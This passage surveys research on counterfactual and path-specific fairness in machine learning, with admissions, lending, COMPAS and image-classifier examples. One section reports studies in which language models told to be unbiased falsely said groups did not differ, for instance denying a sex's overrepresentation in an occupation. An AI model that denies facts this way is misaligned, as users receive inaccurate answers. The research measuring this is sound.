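Two predictions can satisfy the same fairness criterion and still favour different people. Rosenblatt and Witter picked 40 Black men at random from the law school data and compared how the six algorithms ranked them. The full model and the two simple adjustments ranked them in the same order. The unaware, knowledge and residual models each produced a very different order.

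Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair algorithm should preserve the order within each group. If one Black man does better than another under the same unfair conditions, he should also do better once the unfairness is gone. They argue that this would make fair algorithms easier to understand and trust.

They also prove that this requirement can conflict with counterfactual fairness, using an example with two men, Teal and Lucas. A coin toss decides which of them is charming. The algorithm predicts success for short people who are charming and tall people who are not. Each man has a 50% chance of being predicted to succeed at either height, so the algorithm is counterfactually fair, yet changing their height reverses their order. This is possible because the definition compares only the distributions of predictions. The example would fail a stricter version that requires each person's prediction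 to stay exactly the same. Kusner and colleagues considered that version but rejected it as less elegant.

Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, thinks the changes in order are harmless. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), he points out that models which use different information will rank people differently. He also found that the full model's ranking agreed poorly with the students' actual first-year grades, so it is unclear why a fair algorithm should copy that ranking.

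This explains the knowledge model better than the residual model. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a linear regression on the residuals gives them the same weights that the full regression gives the original marks. Computing the residuals subtracts the same averages from everyone in a group, so the order within the group should not change. Rosenblatt and Witter found a different order, which must come from how they built or fitted their residual model. Silva says he does not understand what that model does.

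### Silva's counterexample

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the special case where the prediction uses only background factors that are independent of A. Otherwise it need not. For example, a child's birthplace may be correlated with race without being an effect of it. A counterfactually fair prediction can then use birthplace, and the distribution of predictions will differ by race.

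He rejects the claim that parity leads to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter calculated the number U in their proof, and calling it a background factor does not make it a cause of anyone's grades. They say openly that they are considering someone who has a predictor but no causal model and can build any model they like, and their proof is valid on those terms. But if a university may choose its causal model to suit its predictions, it can call any prediction that satisfies parity counterfactually fair, and counterfactual fairness then adds nothing to parity.

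Silva's counterexample works in the admissions example too. Until now, each applicant has had one background factor, which she would keep in either group. Suppose instead that each applicant has two, U₀ and U₁, so that

X = 70 + U₀ if A = 0

X = 60 + U₁ if A = 1

Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, as before, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is 1 they are equal and nothing has changed. If ρ is 0.5, we know that P's U₁ is 6, but we can only estimate her U₀:

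mean = 0.5 × 6 = 3

standard deviation = 10 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 8.7

In group 0, P would probably have got around 73 marks. Her residualised score there, 60.5 + 0.5U₀, has a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 4.3, while her actual score is 63.5. The residualised prediction is therefore no longer counterfactually fair. With a cut-off of 62, the university admits her, but she would have had only a 50% chance of admission in group 0. Admission rates are still 38% in both groups, because the distribution of marks within each group has not changed.

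A correlation below 1 is quite plausible, because P may owe some of her marks to a teacher she would never have met, or to determination she would never have needed, if she had belonged to the other group.

The university cannot learn ρ from any data. Each applicant belongs to one group and gets one mark, so nobody observes both U₀ and U₁ for the same person. Even randomly assigning people to groups would reveal only how each factor is distributed, not how the two are related. Kusner and colleagues say that assumptions like those about ρ are "in general unfalsifiable", and Silva cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls them metaphysical. Silva wants more work on calculating the range of answers that the data allow. Kusner and colleagues also mention the option of requiring approximate fairness under several rival causal models at once.

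Another difficulty is that when ρ is below 1, P's mark in group 0 could have been almost anything, and her score would have to stay the same whatever it was. A formula that turns a mark and a group into a single score can do this only by giving everyone the same score. Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 instead defines the prediction in terms of U and reports its average over the plausible values of U. In this example, however, that average would still change with P's mark.

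### Who gets into the data

Fawkes and colleagues question the assumption that background factors are independent of the sensitive attribute. Statisticians call a version of this assumption ignorability. In the law school case, it means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have been just like the women who did apply. A randomised trial can justify this assumption because chance decides who gets the treatment. But most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades for a model to adjust.

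Birth sex is roughly random in the whole population, but the problem arises when people's traits affect who gets into the data. Suppose that in the admissions example, with a single U again, only people with at least 60 marks apply. P and Q still apply. A member of group 1 needs a U of at least 0 to apply, while a member of group 0 needs only −10, so applicants from group 1 have a higher U on average. A prediction based on the true U is still counterfactually fair, but the university would admit 76% of the applicants from group 1 and 45% of those from group 0.

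A university that has data only on applicants will not notice this. It finds an average of 68 marks in group 1 and 72.9 in group 0, and concludes that belonging to group 1 lowers a person's mark by 4.9, when it really lowers it by 10. It also puts P 2 marks below the average applicant in her group, though she is 6 above the average for the whole group. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a prediction which is fair according to a standard causal model satisfies parity in the data used to fit that model, even if the model's counterfactuals are wrong. They agree with Rosenblatt and Witter that, in many practical cases, people who try to achieve counterfactual fairness will get only parity.

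The most striking case is a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. If she has still done well enough to apply, she would probably have been outstanding without the disability. But a model fitted to applicants treats her as equivalent to an average applicant who is not disabled.

Silva finds this criticism puzzling. Suppose two applicants have the same mark, only one of them is disabled, and the disability never raises anyone's mark. The disabled applicant would have got at least the same mark without the disability, and the other applicant would have got at most the same mark with the disability. Any prediction that rises with both a person's actual mark and their counterfactual mark therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

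Both sides are right about P. The university that sees only applicants ranks her above a member of group 0 with the same 66 marks, who is 6.9 below his group's average. Silva's argument establishes that she should rank higher, but not by how much. The university estimates that she would have got 70.9 marks in group 0, when the true figure is 76, so it gives her only about half the credit she is due.

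Fawkes and colleagues also devised a test that can sometimes prove that selection into a data set has made the counterfactuals wrong. They applied it to Adult, a widely used data set of people's incomes drawn from the US census. Women are only about 48% as likely as men to appear in it. For ignorability to hold among the people included, each woman's chance of inclusion would have to be about 48% of what it would be if she were a man, so it could never exceed about 48%. But Adult includes everyone in the census who worked and earned more than a small minimum, so women who met these conditions were certain to be included. Ignorability therefore fails, and no standard causal model can get their counterfactuals right. A data set that passes the test may still be unsuitable.

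### When other group criteria match

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue that counterfactual fairness can match any of several group criteria, depending on how the sensitive attribute and the outcome became linked in the data. One of these is equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

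| Source of the link | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | Police are more likely to record crimes by one group, though both commit them equally often | Statistical parity |
| Group and outcome both affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people are both more likely to have a lab test | Equalised odds |
| Group and inputs both affect who is in the data | A bank knows only about people who chose to use it | Calibration |

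They tested this on the Adult data with an invented sensitive attribute, adding each kind of distortion in turn. Each time, their counterfactually fair prediction met the matching criterion almost exactly, with differences between groups of 0.004 or less. Differences on the other criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. They also found that fairness need not reduce accuracy. When the recorded outcomes contained errors, the full model was more accurate on the distorted data (83% against 77%), but the fair model was more accurate on undistorted data (82% against 80%).

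To make these predictions, Anthis and Veitch averaged out the sensitive attribute, A. Averaging fails the test of counterfactual fairness in the admissions example, but it works in their setting because of two assumptions. The first is that A has no effect on the true outcome. The second is that the inputs contain a separate part that holds all the useful information and is not affected by A. The admissions example breaks the first assumption, since belonging to group 1 lowers people's grades. The red car case breaks the second, since aggressiveness and race both affect a single input.

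They also assume faithfulness, meaning that no two causal effects cancel each other out. This lets them prove that statistical parity and counterfactual fairness each imply the other, even though Silva has a counterexample. Residualising deliberately cancels effects, so their proof doesn't cover it.

### Parity among people of equal ability

Silva's objection does not rule out a link between counterfactual fairness and a stricter kind of parity. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, assume that each student has an underlying ability, V, which is independent of the sensitive attribute and can be recovered from the student's record. They prove that a prediction is then counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies parity at every level of V, meaning that predictions for students of equal ability have the same distribution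 in each group. This condition guarantees ordinary parity, but predictions can satisfy ordinary parity without meeting it.

The difference appears in invented data in which higher ability raises the input in one group and lowers it in the other. An adjustment for ordinary parity treats high inputs in the two groups as equivalent, so it matches able people with less able ones. This adjustment removed the overall difference between the groups but left 25% of the original violation of counterfactual fairness. Adjusting at each level of V removed both the overall difference and the violation.

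Their definition differs from the one in Silva's counterexample because they treat everything except V as passing luck, such as a noisy neighbour on the day, and draw it afresh for both versions of the person. Suppose that half the variance of U in the admissions example comes from V and half from luck, and that the university has a separate measure of V. The marks an applicant would get in the two groups then have a correlation of 0.5, as in Silva's case. But the residualised prediction now passes, because P's score with fresh luck has the same distribution in either group. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to decide whether P should keep the same luck in the counterfactual.

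The results also depend on how the analyst estimates V. Generali Lince and colleagues compared Black and white students in the law school data. When they estimated V with Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, adjusting for ordinary parity removed 91% of the violation of counterfactual fairness. When they estimated it with a neural network, the same kind of adjustment made the violation 16.6 times as large as in the unadjusted model.

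### Faces and hair length

Researchers can produce something close to a counterfactual with photographs. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change the apparent sex of people in photographs of celebrities. Human annotators rejected the poor edits, which left 230 images. The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise blond hair and counted how often a classifier's answer changed when the person's apparent sex did.

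An ordinary classifier changed its answer for 10.3% of the images when they were edited. Training it to treat the original and edited versions alike cut this to 2.5%, but the gap in error rates between men and women rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. That gap measures equalised odds, so it does not test statistical parity directly.

Jung and colleagues blame traits that correlate with sex but are not caused by it, such as hair length. The edits were meant to change only features like jawlines and beards, so the training did nothing to reduce the classifier's reliance on hair length and seems to have increased it. When the researchers altered only hair length, the ordinary classifier changed its answer 15.3% of the time and the counterfactually trained one 20.4%. A method that also reduced the reliance on hair length brought the group difference down to 13.2 points, and its answers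 changed with sex for 4.4% of the images. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

Parity would have the same problem, because predictions that rely on hair length will tend to differ between men and women. One could reply that social expectations about sex do cause women to grow their hair, so the edited photographs should have shown different hair too. The dispute would then be about what counts as an effect of sex.

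### Exactly when the two criteria coincide

If a prediction is counterfactually fair, the predictions for group 1 have the same distribution as they would if its members had all belonged to group 0. Statistical parity requires them to have the same distribution as the actual predictions for group 0. A counterfactually fair prediction therefore satisfies parity exactly when the two groups would get the same distribution of predictions if everyone had the same value of A. This condition holds in the original admissions example, but it fails when only people with 60 marks apply, and it will generally fail when a prediction uses birthplace or hair length.

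Inferring counterfactual fairness from parity requires more assumptions. Suppose a formula gives each applicant a single score on a continuous scale, the scores satisfy parity, and the groups would also have the same distribution of scores if everyone had the same value of A, whichever value that was. Changing A for a whole group then leaves its distribution of scores unchanged, but individuals may change places within it. The scores are counterfactually fair exactly when nobody changes places. In the admissions example, this requires ρ to be 1. Rosenblatt and Witter's percentile adjustment satisfies parity by construction, but whether it is also counterfactually fair depends on whether, for example, a woman who ranks above 73% of women would have ranked above 73% of men if she had been a man.

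## Deciding which effects of a sensitive attribute may remain

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the sensitive attribute, whatever it works through. Many people think this removes too much. Their usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where women got in less often than men overall but about as often within departments. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

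| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues calculated that if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have got in, given each department's actual admission rates for each sex.

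To admit women at the men's overall rate without turning away any of the men it admitted, the university would have had to admit about 260 more women. Nearly all the women had applied to departments C to F, so those four would have had to admit about 42% of women and 26% of men. A man rejected by department D could reasonably object to facing a higher standard because other men had applied to department A.

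Chiappa and Gillam (2018) hold in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* that the effect of sex through choice of department "is not unfair". The researchers who first analysed the admissions figures were less sure, because they thought upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields. One woman may have applied to a department because she loved the subject, and another because her school had discouraged her from mathematics, but their application forms would look the same.

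The applicants also had no say in how many places each department offered. The effect of sex therefore has two steps, from sex to department and from department to the chance of admission, and the university has much more control over the second. *Causality for Temporal Unfairness Evaluation and Mitigation* makes a related objection to causal methods in general, that one institution may not be responsible for all the discrimination along a route.

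### Fairness route by route

Path-specific fairness removes only the effects of the sensitive attribute that pass through causal paths judged unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a version in 2017, and Nabi and Shpitser proposed another in 2018. In Chiappa and Gillam's version, which Chiappa developed further in 2019, a decision is fair to a person if changing her sensitive attribute along only the unfair paths would not have changed the decision.

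The admissions example has two routes from A to the first-year grade: a direct one, which costs members of group 1 4 points, and one through the exam mark, which costs them another 5. Write Ŷ(a, X(a′)) for the prediction an applicant would get if the direct route treated her as a member of group a, and her exam mark were the one she would have got in group a′. If g is her actual group and only the direct route is unfair, fairness requires

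Ŷ(0, X(g)) = Ŷ(1, X(g))

If only the exam route is unfair, it requires

Ŷ(g, X(0)) = Ŷ(g, X(1))

If both are unfair, the requirement is Ŷ(0, X(0)) = Ŷ(1, X(1)), which is a strict form of counterfactual fairness.

Chiappa and Gillam satisfy these requirements by choosing a baseline group and computing the prediction as if, along the unfair routes, the applicant belonged to that group. With group 0 as the baseline, the university keeps the cut-off at 62 and adds 4 points to P's full prediction of 59 if the direct route is unfair, and 5 if the exam route is.

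| Unfair routes | Prediction | Admitted, A = 0 / A = 1 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 0.5X − 4A | 73% / 12% | 59 | 65 |
| Direct | 30 + 0.5X | 73% / 34% | 63 | 65 |
| Exam | 65 + 0.5U − 4A | 73% / 42% | 64 | 65 |
| Both | 65 + 0.5U | 73% / 73% | 68 | 65 |

If only the direct route is unfair, the prediction is the one from averaging out, with everyone treated as a member of group 0. If both routes are unfair, it is the one from residualising, with 4.5 points added for everybody. A university that averages out therefore allows the exam route, whether or not it means to, and one that residualises allows neither route. A university could also remove only the exam route, for instance if it thought that unequal schools had caused the gap in marks but that the other 4 points came from paid work that students chose to do.

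According to Chiappa and Gillam, the two earlier methods throw away too much information. Nabi and Shpitser predict without using a person's own values for anything on an unfair route, and Kilbertus and colleagues choose the weights so that the unfair effects cancel. If both routes were unfair in the admissions example, neither method would use the exam, and every applicant would get the same prediction. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct P's mark from 66 to 76, which keeps the information that she did better than most of her group.

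Correcting one variable also changes whatever depends on it. Suppose that schools mark girls down in mathematics, and that low marks put some of them off applying to a mathematical department. The method can correct the marks, work out the choice of department that would have followed, and keep any difference in choice that has other causes. The choice of department can then be treated as partly fair. The analyst needs the school marks and measurements of anything that affects both the marks and later success. If parents' income affects both and nobody recorded it, an ordinary regression cannot separate the effect of sex that passes through the marks from its other effects.

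### Business necessity

Most path-specific methods constrain the unfair routes and say nothing about the others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add a rule for the routes that may remain. They borrow the legal term "business necessity" for the set of permitted routes, and require:

- along a route outside the set, effect of A on Ŷ = 0
- along a route inside the set, effect of A on Ŷ = effect of A on Y

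If the university permits only the exam route, belonging to group 1 must lower the prediction by exactly 5 points, because that is how much it lowers the grade by that route. Averaging out meets this requirement, but leaving A out of the regression lowers the prediction by 5.8 points, because the mark then also acts as a proxy for group.

An empty set leads to statistical parity. A set that contains every route leads to calibration, which Plečko and Bareinboim call predictive parity. No prediction can satisfy both criteria if the groups' outcomes differ, and the proof takes one line:

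P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | Ŷ, A) P(Ŷ | A) = Σ P(Y | Ŷ) P(Ŷ) = P(Y)

The sums are over the possible predictions. We can drop A from the first factor because of calibration and from the second because of parity. The outcome must then be unrelated to the group, which contradicts the assumption.

Plečko and Bareinboim accept this theorem but deny that it forces anyone to choose between two rival ideas of fairness. They argue that the two criteria apply the same pair of rules to different sets, with a spectrum of other sets in between.

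One analysis of the COMPAS scores from Broward County divided the difference between white and non-white defendants into three parts. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means a higher risk for non-white defendants.

| Route | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's score | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through criminal record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
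| Through age and sex, which correlate with race | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

They imagined a court that permits only differences due to age and sex. Northpointe's score fails this test on the other two routes, but their adjusted prediction passes. They say their choice of which differences to permit was arbitrary, so they also tried others. When they permitted none, the groups' predictions were closest together but calibration was worst. When they permitted everything except the direct effect, calibration and accuracy were best but the gap between the groups' predictions was largest.

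One of these findings hardly depends on the choice of set. The direct effect on Northpointe's score is 6 points, but it should be either zero or equal to the direct effect on reoffending, which is also about zero. ("Direct" only means that the effect bypasses the variables in the diagram, so something unrecorded could explain it.) The choice matters more for the effect through criminal records, which people will want to permit if they think that records mainly reflect behaviour, but not if they think that records mainly reflect policing. ProPublica and Northpointe could still disagree about what records reflect, but people can gather evidence on that question.

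*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to continuous attributes such as age. Plečko and Bareinboim's rules concern average effects, and whichever set is chosen, some prediction can satisfy them. Edström and colleagues apply similar rules at every value of the variables, and find that no prediction satisfies them in some cases. The analyst must then decide how much of an unfair effect to tolerate in order to preserve the permitted ones.

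### Relevance instead of origin

None of this determines which routes to permit. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, argues that the answer depends on whether the attribute is relevant to the task. For example, a transport department might predict people's accident rates from their driving ability before it issues licences. Disability is a sensitive attribute and a severe visual impairment reduces driving ability, so the prediction violates counterfactual fairness, but hardly anyone would call it unfair.

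Beigang's alternative, causal relevance fairness, requires that

effect of A on Ŷ ≤ effect of A on Y

so the attribute may influence the prediction only as much as it influences the thing predicted. The argument for this draws on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who holds that one way to wrong people is to fail to treat them as individuals. A landlord does this if he turns down an applicant because of her religion while ignoring her secure job and good references. He gives her religion more weight than it deserves as evidence about whether she will pay the rent.

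This criterion gives the right answer in the red car case. Race has no effect on accidents there, so any surcharge for race is unfair, and leaving race out and averaging it out both fail the criterion. But in the admissions example every prediction passes, including the full prediction, which admits 12% of group 1. They pass because group membership lowers grades by 9 points and changes none of the predictions by more than that.

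This is a problem if some of the 9 points come from lecturers who mark group 1 down. Their prejudice makes group membership causally relevant to grades, and the criterion then lets the university reject applicants because of their group. The driving case avoids this problem because a crash does not depend on what anybody thinks of the driver. Beigang treats ethnicity as irrelevant to reoffending, but courts usually have data on re-arrest, which also depends on whom the police choose to stop. Relevance is therefore a good guide to which effects may remain only if the outcome is free of the unfairness in question.

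### How far back to look

Joshua Loftus, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, suggests that people who disagree about which routes to permit are often disagreeing about how far back in time to correct. *It's About Time* (Loftus, 2023) considers a typical sequence in which someone has a sensitive attribute from early in life, acquires qualifications, achieves measured success, and then faces a decision. Removing only the direct effect on the decision corrects for discrimination by the decision maker. Removing every effect except those through qualifications corrects for whatever happened after the person acquired them. Counterfactual fairness corrects for effects from the start of the sequence, which Loftus calls greater temporal depth.

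Someone who looks only at the admissions decisions Berkeley's departments made in 1973 finds little to correct. We could also ask why women applied to the departments they did, or go back to childhood and ask what their schools taught them. Loftus thinks that looking further back usually sets a stricter standard of fairness. It also means imagining a world less like our own, so the counterfactuals become harder to establish. An employer can test the effect of a name on a CV, but can only guess who would have applied if opportunities had been equal for generations.

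He says that one shallow version of his approach implies that equality of opportunity "essentially justifies all disparities". This version takes people's success as given, regardless of how they came to succeed.

Loftus admits exceptions. If members of a group have been more exposed to a cause of a disease, a prediction that removes every effect of group membership would hide that exposure from the doctor. Going further back would make the prediction less fair to them. The driving licence is a similar case, since an applicant's poor eyesight matters just as much whether she was born with it or developed it last year. Temporal depth therefore explains the Berkeley dispute better than it explains disputes about what a prediction is for.

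### Language models that ignore real differences

Language models provide some evidence of what happens when people treat every difference between groups as unfair. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for these models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then wrote eight tests containing 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question asks which headgear a clothing store with a no-hats rule might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

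The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o looked fairest on the older tests, where they scored between 0.95 and 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were no better at recognising differences. Instructions to be unbiased made the models worse in nearly every case, even on factual questions. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

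Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four tests that depend on values with newer models. The percentages below show how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly when a question called for a distinction. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Test | Asked directly | Asked to reconsider | Asked first whether group matters |
|---|---|---|---|
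| Harm of stereotyped assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Harm of offensive statements | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action in jobs | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. The improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because on the affirmative action test the model answered that group mattered in 97% of cases, when that was the right answer in half. Its accuracy over all the questions fell from 60% to 52%. The researchers also made the models answer with a single letter, so the scores do not show how well they would do with time to reason.

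The scores also depend heavily on how the questions are formatted. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models questions from the same tests in 22 formats that differed only in details such as how the options were labelled. For a typical model and test, the format accounted for 90% of the variation in the difference-awareness score.

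The tests about values also need someone to decide which differences matter. One question is whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, white management analysts, or neither, and the answer marked correct is Black. A person who opposes affirmative action would always be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest these values and advise users to pick the tests that suit their purpose.

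### Who labels the routes

Critics can make the same complaint about path-specific fairness. The method removes whichever effects someone has labelled unfair, so the person who does the labelling decides the whole moral question. A university could defend its admissions by calling every route a business necessity. Defenders reply that somebody makes this judgement anyway. A university that averages out the sensitive attribute has already allowed it to affect admissions through exam scores. With a causal diagram, the university has to state that choice openly, which gives applicants something definite to dispute.

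The reply is right about the routes in the diagram, but the person who draws the diagram chooses those routes. If the diagram has a single arrow from sex to department, nobody can label the influence of schools separately from that of taste. People may also disagree about whether an arrow belongs in the diagram.

Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, measured how much one arrow in a causal model can change loan decisions. He built two simulated loan officers from data on German borrowers. Their causal models were identical, except that the first included a direct effect of gender on credit risk. Each officer approved applicants whose predicted chance of being a good risk was at least 70%. The first approved 24% of women and 83% of men, and the second approved 44% of women and 61% of men. They disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants.

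The two officers' AUCs were 0.563 and 0.555, both not much better than guessing, so there was almost no reason to prefer either on accuracy. Álvarez says that someone who objects to a direct effect of gender may prefer the second officer, but calls this a "normative judgment" that cannot be derived from his measurements. He chose the disagreement between the officers to illustrate the method, so real loan officers may differ less or more.

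The admissions example has the same weakness, since its data also fit a model in which the whole 9-point gap is direct. Two evaluators could agree that the direct route is unfair and the exam route is fair, yet give P different scores, 63 or 68, because they believed different models. P would rank below Q with a 63 and above him with a 68.

An institution can at least check how much its decisions depend on which routes it labels unfair. Under the original equations, with group 0 as the baseline, P passes the cut-off if at least one route is unfair, but she ranks above Q only if both are. The university therefore has to defend a stronger moral claim if it gives P its only remaining place than if it admits everyone with a prediction of 62.

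## What happens to people after an adjusted decision

Suppose the university in the admissions example residualises, and so admits 38% of each group. P, whose expected first-year grade is 59, gets a place, and Q, whose expected grade is 65, does not. The students' grades then follow the same equation as before. Those from group 0 average 70 and those from group 1 average 61, the same 9-point gap as among the applicants, because the university changed only who gets in. It removed the effect of group from the prediction and the decision, but not from the later grades.

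An average of 61 may be nothing to worry about. To see how many students get into trouble, let actual grades vary around the expected grade with a standard deviation of 8, and let anyone with less than 50 fail the year. The results depend on which prediction the university uses with its cut-off of 62 (group 0 comes first in each pair):

| Prediction | Admitted | Average grade of those admitted | Share of them who fail |
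|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 73% / 12% | 67.3 / 64.4 | 2% / 4% |
| Averaged | 58% / 21% | 68.4 / 62.8 | 2% / 6% |
| Residualised | 38% / 38% | 70.0 / 61.0 | 1% / 10% |

Selecting students by the residualised prediction equalises admission rates but produces the most unequal exam results among those admitted, because students in group 0 need a higher expected grade to get in than students in group 1. Under the full prediction, everyone needs the same expected grade, so the admitted students from the two groups are fairly similar.

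Residualising hasn't necessarily harmed group 1. Out of 1,000 applicants from that group, the full prediction admits 115, of whom about 5 fail. The residualised prediction admits 382, of whom about 37 fail. The number who pass rises from 110 to 345. Anyone who objects to the 32 extra failures has to explain why they outweigh the 235 extra passes.

### Discrimination that continues

In a supplement to "Counterfactual Fairness", Kusner and colleagues respond to a reviewer who asked what happens if people go on discriminating after a fair decision. They imagine that banks lend fairly to male and female business owners, but customers still avoid businesses owned by women, so more of those businesses fail. They concede that a fair prediction cannot change the customers, and that banks may think it unfair to have to lend at rates that ignore the real chances of success.

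They hope for a feedback effect. Fair lending would create more successful businesses owned by women, even if some loans went bad, and this might gradually weaken the customers' prejudice. They admit that nobody can calculate such effects precisely, and they offer no evidence of how large the effects would be.

Feedback can also work in the opposite direction, as Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which studied how loans affect borrowers' credit scores. The lender in the earlier example made 45 loans in each group to achieve parity, and in the second group 30 borrowers repaid and 15 defaulted. If a default lowers a credit score by twice as much as a repayment raises it, these loans leave the group's average score unchanged, whereas the 30 good loans alone would have raised it. If a default lowers a score by more than that, the average falls,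 and the policy makes it harder for the group to borrow in future. Liu and colleagues also found that parity can help a group if the lender had previously been too cautious with it. They studied rules about group rates, not counterfactual fairness, but the same arithmetic applies to any adjustment that leads to loans people cannot repay.

In these cases the applicants' prospects already differed when the institution made its decision, but differences can also arise entirely afterwards. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job training programme that admits everyone on equal terms but loses some trainees because they have no transport or have to look after relatives. In real data from a training programme, the researchers found that one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely than another to get an internship, though that figure alone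 does not show which obstacle was responsible. Similarly, two drivers may pay the same premium for the same car insurance cover, yet the insurer may approve their claims at different rates or make one of them wait longer for the money.

### Who pays when it goes wrong

Silva thinks this is a better criticism of counterfactual fairness than the technical ones. He asks whether a university helps an applicant like P by admitting her when she is still less likely to graduate than other students. A less demanding course might suit her better, even if less prestigious. He asks the same about a loan to a business owner whose neighbours are prejudiced against him. The risk of default is real, and if the business fails he will be in debt.

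His first answer is that a higher risk of failure is not a certainty, and institutions should not be fatalistic about it. He suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then ranking everybody else by the counterfactually fair one. The effect depends on how strict the screen is. In the admissions example, a minimum expected grade of 55 would make no difference, since the weakest students admitted under the residualised prediction have an expected grade of 57.5. A minimum of 60 would exclude P and cut group 1's admission rate from 38% to 21%, while group 0's stayed at 38%. The university therefore still has to decide how much risk is too much, and a strict limit brings back much of the disparity that the adjustment had removed.

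Silva's second answer is that refusing risky applicants seems kind only because applicants bear most of the harm if they fail. He would like society to share that burden. Governments or charities could reduce what disadvantaged borrowers stand to lose, tax incentives could encourage banks to lend, and universities could let struggling students transfer quickly to a more suitable course.

These proposals protect different people. A tax incentive covers the bank's losses, but the borrower still owes the money unless the bank also writes off the debt, and the bank has less reason to choose its borrowers carefully. A fund that refunded the fees of students who fail would help the students themselves, and it might not be very expensive, since it would pay out for about 10 of every 100 students from group 1. But it could not give those students back the year, and it would do nothing for the other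 90, whose grades would still be well below those of group 0 when they applied for jobs. The transfer scheme looks like the best of the three for P, if the other course would suit her.

Nobody can tell from the predictions whether it would. An expected grade of 59 means that P would probably do worse than Q at this university, but P needs to compare how she would do here with how she would do elsewhere, and the predictions don't cover that. If the university makes P an offer and tells her that applicants like her have a 13% chance of failing, she can also decide for herself whether to take the risk, whereas refusing her for her own good takes that choice away. This defence of the adjusted decision is much stronger if the university does give her the figure, and if she could recover from failing.

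### Policies that nobody would choose

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that institutions that adopt causal definitions of fairness nearly always end up with policies that everyone involved would want to replace, including those who care most about diversity.

They imagine college officials who all want to admit students who will graduate, but who place different values on diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with traits x is

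u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, 0 if not)

where the target group is one that has been underrepresented in the past. An official with λ = 0 cares only about graduation, and one with λ = 0.25 would accept a chance of graduation 25 percentage points lower in order to admit a member of the target group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy, with no more places, is better in the opinion of every official.

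The theorem also covers other preferences, as long as the officials agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within the same group. They may disagree about how to weigh one group against another.

Given such preferences, any policy that is not dominated has a cut-off for each group and admits everybody above it. With two groups and a limited number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college has only one free choice. Most definitions of fairness impose more than one condition. For example, a causal version of equalised odds requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share among those who would not. The college can choose its cut-offs to meet the first condition, but it will then meet the second only by luck, and after a slight change in the applicants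 it would no longer do so. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies this definition is strongly dominated. They prove the same for counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

They illustrated the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belonged to the target group. This group had had fewer educational opportunities, so on average its members were less prepared and had lower test scores. The college saw only race and test scores. For an official with λ = 0.25, the researchers computed the best policy that satisfied each definition. For each of these policies, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more of the target group.

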